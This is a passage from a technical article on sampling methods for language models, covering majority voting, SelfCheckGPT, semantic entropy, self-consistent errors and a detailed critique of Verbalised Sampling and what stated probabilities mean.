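where each bracket counts 1 if that reply gave the answer a, and 0 if not. With 40 samples per question, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. For UL2, a much smaller model, it rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Access to token probabilities would not have helped, because the model gave its replies similar probabilities. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability of the reply, adjusted for length, they got 74.1%. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote.

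*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the right answer can win a vote even when the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. The guide adds that accuracy improves steadily with more samples, but this isn't true when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. For example, with two possible answers and a 40% chance of the right one, a vote of three samples is right 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

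Majority voting over repeated samples often makes a model less likely to answer a hard question correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 replies to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 70 points.

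Repeated sampling adds little accuracy on questions that are already easy for the model. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled up to 15 replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics and had a model pick the most consistent answer, rather than taking a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6% but took about fifteen times as many tokens, and three samples were enough to reach 99.2%. Loo also reports that the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on a set of 250 factual questions, which amounts to one more correct answer.

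### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

A vote needs short answers that a program can match. For longer text, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses repetition to find statements that the model may have made up. The idea is that a model which has learned a fact will repeat it, while invented details will change from run to run. The user takes the passage to check, samples N more passages from the same prompt, and compares each sentence with every sample. In the version that works by prompting, a language model answers whether the sample supports the sentence. The score for sentence i is

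S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

where x is 0 if the sample supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the reply is unclear. If a biography gives 1947 as a birth year and four of five samples give other years, the sentence scores 0.8.

In tests on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, the method beat the other detectors in the comparison, including some that use token probabilities. The prompting version was clearly the best, but it needs 200 further calls to check a ten-sentence passage against 20 samples.

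Later work changes what the detector compares. A sentence can mix true and false claims, so *FactSelfCheck* (2025) breaks the text into single facts, each stating a relation between two things. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a less compute-intensive module that counts how often a reply's words, or close synonyms, appear across the samples.

Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary. The user samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model usually judges. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" would therefore form one group. The full method weights the groups by token probabilities. In the version that needs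 only samples, p_c is simply the share of answers in group c, and the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_k ln p_k)

for k groups. If six of ten answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, H is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy was consistently better than token-level measures at finding errors, and suggests using it as a safety gate in clinical work. That seems reasonable for arbitrary errors, but the gate would let through any mistake the model makes every time.

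### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" in 20 of 20 runs, its semantic entropy is 0 and a vote is unanimous. The runs are good evidence that the model will say Sydney again, but they are no evidence that Sydney is the capital. Another 2,000 runs would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer.

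Tan and colleagues tested how well detectors handle such cases. They sampled 15 replies to each question in addition to the model's most likely one, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 replies meant the same thing. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since answers that never vary have the lowest possible entropy. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

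Access to token probabilities would have helped only a little. The probability of the answer, used as a detector, had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors.

Reasoning appears to make models repeat their errors more. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the weights the same, and measured how often two wrong answers to one problem coincide. If n replies are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the measure is

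C = sum over wrong answers a of n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

With five wrong replies, four of them identical, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. For the larger model on competition mathematics, C rose from 0.30 with reasoning off to 0.49 with it on, and it rose in all ten comparisons that Althoubi made. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning on. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight replies were right averaged 14%, against 37% with reasoning off. Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, but their remaining errors are harder to detect from disagreement among replies.

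Even for small models without a reasoning mode, high agreement among replies can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Bahuguna found that on the questions where replies agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and only 28.6% of the time for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B did better on questions where its replies agreed less.

A second model from another family can help catch self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The detector that Tan and colleagues built on this finding uses a second model's internal activations, but a user who sees only text can send the question to both models and look for disagreement. This misses errors the models share, such as a misconception common in the training text of both. The user still has to test the method on questions with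 known answers to find out how often unanimous answers are right.

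## Verbalised Sampling: asking for several answers with their probabilities

Repeated sampling shows how varied a model's answers are, but it can't make them more varied. In Verbalised Sampling (VS), the user tries to get more varied answers by asking for several at once, such as five jokes, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues published the method in October 2025, with a theory of why models repeat themselves, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

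### The prompt and its variants

The general-purpose version goes in the system prompt. It tells the model to write five possible responses to each query, give each one a numeric probability, and sample at random from the full distribution. The user's request, such as "Write a short story about a bear", stays the same. In the printed example for coffee, the model replies with five jokes, including "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself". Their probabilities range from 0.06 to 0.15 and add up to 0.47, which leaves room for other jokes, though what the probabilities measure is a separate question.

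The experiments compare three forms of VS with simpler prompts:

| Prompt | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Direct | One response per call |
| List | k responses in one reply |
| Multi-turn | One response, then another in each later turn of the conversation |
| VS-Standard | k responses in one reply, each with a probability |
| VS-CoT | Step-by-step reasoning, then the same as VS-Standard |
| VS-Multi | k responses with numbers, then k more in each later turn |

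Each prompt has to produce the same total number of responses, N. Thirty jokes take thirty calls with the direct prompt and six with VS-Standard at k = 5. Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops when k is too large, which is a reason not to request all thirty in a single call.

A user can add a probability threshold to the prompt, for example by asking for responses with a probability below 0.10 each. The threshold is only an instruction, and nothing in the system checks the probabilities the model writes against its token probabilities.

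### The proposed cause: raters prefer familiar text

Post-training on human preferences relies on a reward, a score that predicts which responses people will prefer. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reward for a response y to a prompt x has two main parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how useful the response really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and α is the extra weight that raters put on familiar text. The full version has a third term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Zhang and colleagues call the raters' preference for familiar text typicality bias. The idea comes from psychology experiments, which have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to believe text that is easy to read.

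Training then looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 when they match, and it grows very large when one of them almost never produces answers that are common in the other. The constant β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the base model. This problem has a known solution:

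π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp[r(x, y) / β]

Substituting the two-part reward gives a factor exp[(α/β) log π_ref], which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. It combines with the π_ref already there:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp[r_true(x, y) / β], where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful responses, the last factor is the same and drops out. This leaves the base distribution raised to the power γ, where γ is above 1 whenever α is positive. The effect is like sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, but applied to whole responses instead of single tokens.

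Suppose a base model knows four equally good coffee jokes, and α is 0.4. With β = 0.4, γ is 2, and with β = 0.1 it is 5:

| Joke | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53.3% | 78.8% |
| B | 30% | 30.0% | 18.7% |
| C | 20% | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| D | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

For γ = 2, the squares of the base probabilities are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so joke A now has probability 0.16/0.30, or about 0.53. The probabilities of real responses can differ much more. If one joke is a thousand times as probable as another in the base model, it becomes a million times as probable at γ = 2.

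To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and computed the average log-probability per token of each response under two base models. They then fitted the standard model of paired choices, in which

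log-odds that response 1 gets the higher helpfulness rating = α × (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

where ℓ is the average log-probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. At α = 0.57, a response whose average is higher by 0.5 wins about 57% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

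This is good evidence that raters favour text that is more probable under a base model, but it doesn't establish that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in other useful ways, and the more probable one may be clearer. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response while the test uses the average per token, and because β varies between training runs. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much collapse it causes.

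In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was also the more probable one more often than chance, in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs depending on the dataset and the base model, compared with 50% by chance. This test does not adjust for correctness, which most of these datasets do not rate separately, so the preferred responses may have been more probable because they were better answers. In one of the four, UltraFeedback, the preferences come from GPT-4, not from people.

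### Why asking for a distribution might help

If post-training favours the base model's most probable response, the result depends on what counts as a response. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", the response is one joke, and for "Tell me five jokes about coffee", it is a list. Zhang and colleagues make three claims about the extreme case of a fully collapsed model, which always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

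1. A direct prompt returns the base model's most probable joke every time.
2. A list prompt returns one fixed list of k jokes. Someone who picks from the list at random gets each joke with probability 1/k, even if the base model gives one of them 40% and another 10%.
3. A distribution prompt, their name for VS, returns one fixed list of jokes y₁ to y_k with stated probabilities p₁ to p_k. Someone who picks according to those probabilities gets joke yᵢ with probability pᵢ. If the list contains every possible response and each pᵢ equals π_ref(yᵢ | x), the picks follow the base model's distribution exactly.

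The first two claims follow directly from the assumption of complete collapse. The third is proved constructively, by choosing the values of pᵢ that make it true, so the proof shows what the format can represent but gives no reason to expect a model to write those values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model must be accurate enough for the proof to apply, and add that if each stated probability is off by at most ε, the final probabilities are too. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on how large ε is in practice. The list must also include every possible answer, which is easy when the prompt asks for a US state but impossible when it asks for a joke.

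The contrast with the list prompt is also weaker than it looks, because the second claim assumes that every item on the list is different. A list with repeats can represent unequal probabilities, for example by containing "heads" seven times and "tails" three times.

Zhang and colleagues tested the third claim on the request "Name a US state". They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for all possible answers with probabilities, averaged the probabilities over ten runs, and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude, compared with 0.44 for a list that gives all fifty states equal probabilities. The direct prompt scored about 15 and 16 for the two models because its answers were so concentrated; Claude answered "California" 95% of the time.

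The stated probabilities therefore carried information about which states people write about most. How often people write about a state is not quite the same as the base model's distribution over answers. Counts of "Washington" and "New York" in web text include the cities, and RedPajama is only a stand-in for the two models' undisclosed training data. Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

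In most of their other experiments, the researchers pool all the responses and measure how varied they are, without using the stated probabilities. Under the theory, VS and the list prompt should do equally well in these experiments. If VS does better, asking for probabilities must change which responses the model writes, and none of the three claims covers that. In the ICML version of the abstract, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the request relieves the pressure to give a single typical answer, but a list prompt should do that too.

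### Poems, stories and jokes

The comparison with the list prompt therefore matters more than the comparison with the direct prompt. For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. They generated 30 responses per prompt, five per call, at a temperature of 0.7. They tested nine models on poems and stories and ten on jokes. An embedding model turned each response into a vector, giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses, written as a percentage. A score of 0 means the responses are all alike.

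| Task | Direct | List | VS-Standard | VS-CoT | VS-Multi | Share of the VS-Standard gain that the list prompt also achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 | 23.2 | 66% |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 36.0 | 59% |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 62.8 | 89% |

The abstract reports that VS makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting. Compared with the list prompt, VS-Standard is 1.20 times as diverse on poems, 1.17 times on stories and only 1.06 times on jokes. (The joke scores for the ten separate models average 57.5 for the list prompt, slightly below the 58.8 in the summary, which would make its share 85%.)

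VS-Standard beat the list prompt for every model on stories and jokes, and for seven of the nine on poems. For the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the list prompt was ahead by less than a point.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality, VS-Standard and the list prompt scored within half a point of each other on all three tasks. Both scored slightly below the direct prompt, by at most 2.8 points, on stories. VS-Multi scored 66.4 on poems, against 61.9 for the direct prompt, but it scored lowest of all the prompts on jokes.

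Embeddings can miss differences that a reader would notice, so Zhang and colleagues also recruited 30 people per task to rate pairs of responses from the same prompt type, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The raters compared style in poems, plot in stories, and set-up and punchline in jokes.

| Task | Direct | List | VS-Standard | Share of the gain that the list prompt also achieves |
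|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |

For stories, asking for a plain list made almost no difference to the human ratings, and nearly all of the gain came with the request for probabilities. For jokes it was the other way round. These ratings are the best evidence that asking for probabilities does something a list doesn't, but they are limited. Each average comes from 30 pairs on ten topics, with a single model per task: Gemini 2.5 Pro for poems, DeepSeek-R1 for stories and Qwen3-235B for jokes. Raters also agreed only moderately on poems. The paper's headline improvement of 25.7% in human ratings matches the result for poems against the direct prompt. Against the list prompt, the improvement for poems is about 15%.

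### Simulated donors, factual lists and mathematics problems

The other experiments test whether more varied output is useful. The table below gives the main result of each, and the text after it explains the measures.

| Test | Direct | List | VS | Share of the gain that the list prompt also achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations: gap from real donors (lower is better) | 0.390 | 0.287 | 0.198 | 54% |
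| Open-ended questions: share of correct answers found | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 95% |
| Open-ended questions: KL divergence from web text (lower is better) | 14.43 | 4.27 | 3.50 | 93% |
| Accuracy after training on synthetic mathematics problems | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% | 67% |

**Donations.** In an earlier study, one person tried to persuade another to give part of a $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. Zhang and colleagues simulated 200 of these conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the persuader and the tested model as the person being persuaded, using the real participant's persona. At each turn the tested model wrote several possible replies, and a program chose one to continue the conversation. The gap in the table is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all possible amounts, between the shares of simulated and real donors who gave at most that amount.

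VS brought the overall spread of simulated donations considerably closer to the real one. DeepSeek-R1 with VS scored 0.114 (lower is better), slightly better than the 0.119 of a small Llama model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 739 real conversations. But VS barely helped predict what a given person would do. The average difference between the simulated and real donations in the same conversation fell from 0.649 to 0.625.

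This is also one of the few experiments that use the stated probabilities. In one version, the model wrote five replies and the program picked one according to their probabilities, which gave a gap of 0.246. In the version in the table, the model chose how many replies to write and the program picked one with equal chances. The second version did better, but the two also differ in the number of replies, so this doesn't prove that using the probabilities was harmful.

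**Open-ended questions.** Each of the 40 questions, such as "Name a chemical element", has at least 20 correct answers. With 100 answers per question, the direct prompt found only a tenth of the correct ones. The list prompt and VS-Standard both found about two thirds, and about 96% of their answers were correct, so nearly all of the gain here comes from asking for a list. VS-Multi found somewhat more of the correct answers, at 71%.

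**Mathematics problems.** Developers often train small models on problems that a larger model has written, and repetitive problems make poor training material. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition-style problems with each prompt, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. Zhang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models on each set and tested them on three collections of mathematics problems. The models averaged 32.8% without this training. Training on problems from the direct prompt lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from VS-Multi raised it to 37.5%, the best result.

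The gain doesn't depend on every problem being sound. One of the printed VS examples involves a line from corner A of a triangle that bisects the angle at corner C, which is impossible.

A related experiment asked GPT-4.1 for wrong but plausible solutions to school mathematics problems. Such solutions can also be useful in training. With the direct prompt, the model gave a wrong solution, as asked, only 34% of the time. The rate was 65% with the list prompt, 74% with VS-Standard and 89% with VS-CoT.

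More variety could reduce accuracy or safety, so Zhang and colleagues checked both. On 300 short factual questions, the answer with the highest stated probability was right 32.9% of the time on average with VS-Standard, compared with 31.0% for the direct prompt. Accuracy fell for some models, including Qwen3-235B, which dropped from 41.6% to 38.1%. On 353 harmful requests, six models refused 97.5% of the time with VS-Standard, 97.2% with the list prompt and 98.2% with the direct prompt.

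### How diversity changes during post-training

The developers of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, released versions from several stages of post-training, which let Zhang and colleagues run the poem task on each. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With the direct prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after training on worked examples and to 10.8% after the next stage, training on preferences. With VS, it stayed at about 30% throughout. After preference training, VS had therefore kept roughly two thirds of the base model's diversity, while the direct prompt had kept less than a quarter.

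These results only partly fit the theory. Typicality bias, as Zhang and colleagues define it, acts through preference data, and preference training did halve the score. But the score had already more than halved in the earlier stage, when the model learned only from worked examples. Something else must have caused that first drop, and Zhang and colleagues mention that training on examples can reduce diversity. Part of the base model's 45.4% may also be unwanted variety, since a base model is worse at keeping to the task.

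VS recovers much of the lost diversity, which is useful whatever the cause. This suggests that post-training leaves the model able to write less typical poems, and mainly makes it less likely to do so when asked for just one.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

Zhang and colleagues varied several parts of the method, mostly on the poem task with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

**How the prompt asked for probabilities** made little difference. The seven versions tested included a percentage, a "confidence" that the response is typical, and perplexity, a measure on which a lower number means a more probable text. All seven gave more diversity than the baseline prompts on poems, and none was clearly best overall. This counts against the idea that VS works because the model writes accurate probabilities, since few people would expect a model to compute its own perplexity correctly. It fits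 better with the idea that asking for any such number makes the model consider less typical responses.

Zhang and colleagues don't compare VS with a prompt that asks for a list of responses as different from each other as possible. If that prompt did as well as VS, asking for probabilities would be unnecessary for creative writing.

Raising **the number of responses per call** (k) from 1 to 20 increased diversity but lowered quality, for both the list prompt and VS. At a given level of diversity, VS generally had the higher quality.

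Lowering **the threshold**, the limit on each response's probability, generally makes responses more diverse on creative tasks. On open-ended questions, which have a limited number of answers, this works only up to a point. With GPT-4.1, the share of correct answers found was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell slightly at 0.01. Precision also tended to fall as the threshold went down. Below 0.01 the models often returned nothing, which is reasonable if a question has only 30 answers and each must have a probability under 1%.

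**Sampling settings** such as temperature can be adjusted alongside VS. At temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, VS balanced diversity and quality better than the direct and list prompts did, so its gain over the direct prompt is not just a result of the fairly low temperature of 0.7 used in the main experiments.

### Later tests by other researchers

The results in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) are less favourable to VS. The paper compared VS with a plain request to list all the answers the model can think of, using Llama 8B and GPT-4o, neither of which Zhang and colleagues had prompted with VS. Its measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the best total possible for that number of answers. A repeated joke therefore counts only once, and a bad joke adds little to the score.

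They tested four prompts. Two put the request in the user's message, with and without probabilities. The other two used the system prompt from the VS paper, again with and without probabilities, but asked for all possible responses instead of five. With 50 answers per question, the scores were:

| Prompt | Llama 8B, fixed answers | GPT-4o, fixed answers | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
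|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| System prompt, without probabilities | 72.0% | 68.1% | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| System prompt, with probabilities (VS) | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The fixed-answer questions ask for things like a day of the week, and the open-ended ones for things like a funny joke. The plain request beat the VS system prompt in all four columns and at all other sample sizes above one, so Liu and colleagues left VS out of their main experiments.

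However, most of the difference must come from the system prompt's wording or its format, which puts each response inside a tag, because the system prompt did much worse than the plain request even without probabilities. Adding probabilities to the system prompt left the score level or raised it, by as much as 7 points for Llama on fixed answers, but adding them to the plain request lowered three of the four scores. Whether probabilities help seems to depend on the rest of the prompt, and for GPT-4o they did more harm than good.

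The measure may also somewhat understate how well VS does on the open-ended questions. The quality scores come from a reward model, a network trained to predict preferences. If Zhang and colleagues are right about typicality bias, such a network will tend to give lower scores to the unusual answers VS is meant to produce. But GPT-4o's score also fell on the questions with fixed answers, which need no reward model, when probabilities were added to the plain request.

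The two papers test different things, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. The original experiments on creative writing used short lists of long texts and measured how much the texts differed in meaning. Liu and colleagues used lists as long as the model would write and counted distinct answers. Someone who wants as many short answers as possible should probably start with the plain request. For stories, the human ratings are still a reason to try VS, since the later test didn't measure differences in plot.

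Liu and colleagues also measured a drawback that VS shares with every prompt that asks for a list. On open-ended questions, answers were up to two thirds shorter when the model listed them all at once than when it gave one at a time. The listed answers were also worse on average, and their quality declined as the list went on.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, February 2026) combines VS with a change to the model itself. The researchers took three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and replaced a block of layers in each with the same layers from its base model. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they replaced layers 12 to 17. They chose each block with a quick test in which the model had to produce a random digit or letter from a given range, and kept the block that gave the most variety without too many invalid answers.

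They then used a VS prompt on the 40 open-ended questions from the original paper, with four answers per call and 128 per question. With VS, the restored model found a wider range of correct answers than the ordinary post-trained model in all three model families, and its precision stayed high. VS evidently doesn't recover all the diversity that post-training removes, which agrees with the Tulu results. The experiment didn't include a list prompt, so it can't show whether the probabilities contributed anything. Restoring layers needs no further training, but it requires the weights of both models, so a user with only text access can't do it.

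### Cost, delay and weaker models

Zhang and colleagues name two main limitations, the first of which is cost. Their experiments give every prompt the same total number of responses. That comparison is fair for a user who wants thirty jokes, but a user who wants one story has to pay for five. If a story takes 400 tokens, the reply takes at least 2,000, and the user has to wait for all five stories before choosing one. A user who always takes the response with the highest stated probability will probably end up with the most typical story again.

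The second limitation is that VS depends on the model's ability. Writing several good responses, estimating a probability for each and keeping to a format is harder than writing one response, and a weaker model may do it badly. On poems, VS-Standard lowered the quality score by an average of 4.3 points for two smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 2.7 points for their larger versions, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. VS-Multi raised the score by 0.7 and 5.0 points, respectively.

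Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from VS. This finding is based on the same four models on the poem task, and their individual results are less clear. With VS-Standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained far more than Flash (14.8 points against 6.2), but GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1-mini (4.6 against 6.4). On stories and jokes, the smaller model in each pair gained slightly more. A small model's responses may therefore be as varied as a large one's, and the greater risk is that their quality will be lower.

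## What a stated probability could be a probability of

A VS prompt includes a request for a probability beside each response, but it usually doesn't specify what the number is the probability of. Nor do many requests for a percentage after an answer. Suppose someone asks a model which US state has the most large earthquakes and how probable the answer is, and the model replies "California, 60%". The right answer is Alaska. The 60% could be an estimate of any of the quantities below. All the values except the 0% are invented.

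| What the 60% could estimate | Value in this example | How to check such figures |
|---|---|---|
| How often this model answers "California" | 95% | Run the prompt many times and count |
| How many people would answer "California" | 75% | Ask a sample of people |
| The chance that "California" is correct | 0% | Look up the answers to many such questions |
| The chance that the next large US earthquake will be in California | 10% | Compare many such forecasts with what happens |

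The 60% is 35 points too low if it estimates the model's own behaviour and 60 points too high if it estimates correctness, so we have to decide what it refers to before we can say how accurate it is.

For some questions only one or two of these readings make sense. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asks models for the probability of choosing each of 300 US airports as a destination. No airport is correct, so a natural comparison is with real travellers' choices. Written numbers may suit this kind of comparison better than token probabilities. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites work by Meister and colleagues in which the distributions of human opinion that models wrote out were closer to the real ones than those read from log-probabilities.

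How common an answer is among people can also differ from how common it is in the text a model learns from, because people write more about some things than others.

### Five coffee jokes

Dividing the stated probabilities of the five coffee jokes in the VS paper by their total, 0.47, makes them add up to 1:

| Joke | Stated probability | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Espresso is "a good shot" | 0.12 | 0.255 |
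| Error 404, coffee not found | 0.07 | 0.149 |
| The latte that went to therapy | 0.15 | 0.319 |
| Cold brew's gap year | 0.07 | 0.149 |
| Coffee and anger management | 0.06 | 0.128 |
| Total | 0.47 | 1 |

Rescaling multiplies every number by about 2.13 and keeps the ratios the same, so the latte joke is still 2.5 times as probable as the one about anger management. But the original numbers left some probability for other jokes, and the rescaled ones don't. The 0.319 is the probability of picking the latte joke when the choice is limited to these five, which is useful for a program that has to pick one of them.

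What the missing 0.53 refers to depends on the reading:

- **The model's answers to a direct prompt.** The 0.53 would belong to all the jokes that aren't on the list, including the one about the coffee that got mugged, which all five direct requests produced. Even if that joke had the whole 0.53 to itself, the chance of five in a row would be 0.53⁵, or about 4%. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate mode collapse, so it isn't a random sample, but the stated numbers fit this reading badly.
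- **The model's answers to the VS prompt.** The 0.53 would belong to jokes that could have been on the list but weren't. It is still unclear whether 0.15 is the chance that any one item is the latte joke or the chance that the joke appears somewhere in the reply. If each of the five items had an independent 15% chance of being the latte joke, it would appear in 56% of replies.
- **Coffee jokes in written text.** The 0.53 would cover every other coffee joke, and these five would make up nearly half of all the coffee jokes ever written down, which is hard to believe.
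- **A rating of how typical each joke is.** Ratings don't have to add up to 1, so nothing would be missing.

A joke can't be correct or incorrect in the way a fact can, so the chance of being correct doesn't apply here.

The prompt can specify which meaning is intended. Zhang and colleagues tested seven wordings, including one that requests the probability "relative to the full distribution" and another that requests the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the response's tokens. For a joke of 25 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, that sum would be about 30, and a lower number would mean a more probable joke. All seven wordings gave similar gains in diversity, so VS evidently works even when the meaning of the numbers changes.

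### A hundred-word story

For longer responses, one reading can be ruled out by arithmetic. The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring* prints a VS prompt that asks for 100-word stories about a bear. A story of that length takes about 130 tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.3 given the ones before it, the probability of the exact text is

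0.3¹³⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶⁸

If a model wrote 0.10 beside such a story and the number referred to that exact text, it would be too high by a factor of about 10⁶⁷. For the text to have a probability of 0.10, the geometric mean of its token probabilities would need to be about 0.98. That is possible for a short joke that the model repeats almost word for word, but not for stories that vary.

Even the most probable long text can have a tiny probability. Aboulalaâ considers a model whose most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. After 100 steps, the text made of those tokens has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, so a random draw will almost never produce it.

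Lowering the optional probability threshold in the VS prompt generally makes creative responses more varied. If the threshold applied to the probability of the exact text, the instruction would have no effect, because virtually any story would already fall below 0.10. The instruction must therefore work in some other way.

At best, then, the 0.10 is the probability of a kind of story. One of the VS stories that Zhang and colleagues print is about Bernard, a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle. Suppose the model writes about a bear accountant once in 10,000 stories, about a bear with a human job once in 100, and about a bear in a comic situation once in 10. Bernard's story belongs to all three kinds. A stated probability of 0.10 would be right for the broadest kind and 1,000 times too high for the narrowest.

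To check the number, someone would have to define the kinds of story in advance, run the prompt many times and sort the stories. The VS prompt doesn't define any kinds, so two people could sort the same stories differently and disagree about whether the 0.10 was accurate.

### Fifty US states

The request "Name a US state" avoids this problem because it has only fifty possible answers, all short. It also provides the best evidence that the numbers in a VS reply can be informative. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequency of state names in web text.

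For a reference distribution P and an estimate Q, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over outcomes of P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with each outcome weighted by its probability under P. A value of 0.12 means that the frequency in the text is about 1.13 times the stated probability on this logarithmic average, though individual states can be further off in either direction. Giving all fifty states the same probability would produce a divergence of 0.44 and a ratio of 1.55, so the divergence for Claude's numbers is nearly three quarters lower.

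The stated distribution was also about as uneven as the one in the text. Its divergence from equal probabilities was 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the text.

In the same experiment, the possible meanings give very different probabilities for "California". Claude gave that answer 95% of the time with the direct prompt, but California accounts for less than 20% of the mentions in the web text, where New York is the most common name. "California" is also a correct answer every time. A stated probability that matched the web text would therefore be a very poor estimate of how often Claude gives that answer when asked directly, and of whether the answer is correct.

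The average over ten trials probably looks better than the single reply someone typically gets from sending the prompt once. KL divergence is convex, so the average of ten lists is no further from the reference than the lists are on average.

Jhang notes that the appendix of the VS paper makes similar comparisons for countries and programming languages. In all of these comparisons, the target is how often each answer occurs, so they provide no evidence on whether a stated probability is a good estimate of the chance that an answer is correct or that an event will happen.

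### What researchers do with the numbers

For their main results on open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues ignored the stated probabilities and counted how often each answer appeared. This gave a KL divergence of 3.50 for VS-Standard, which can't be compared directly with the 0.12 for the states. Many correct answers never appear in 100 responses, and KL divergence penalises those zero counts heavily. A model that states probabilities can avoid zeros by giving every answer on a list a small probability.

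One version of the donation experiment, by contrast, used the stated probabilities as the chances of picking each reply, and the test on factual questions used them as a measure of correctness.

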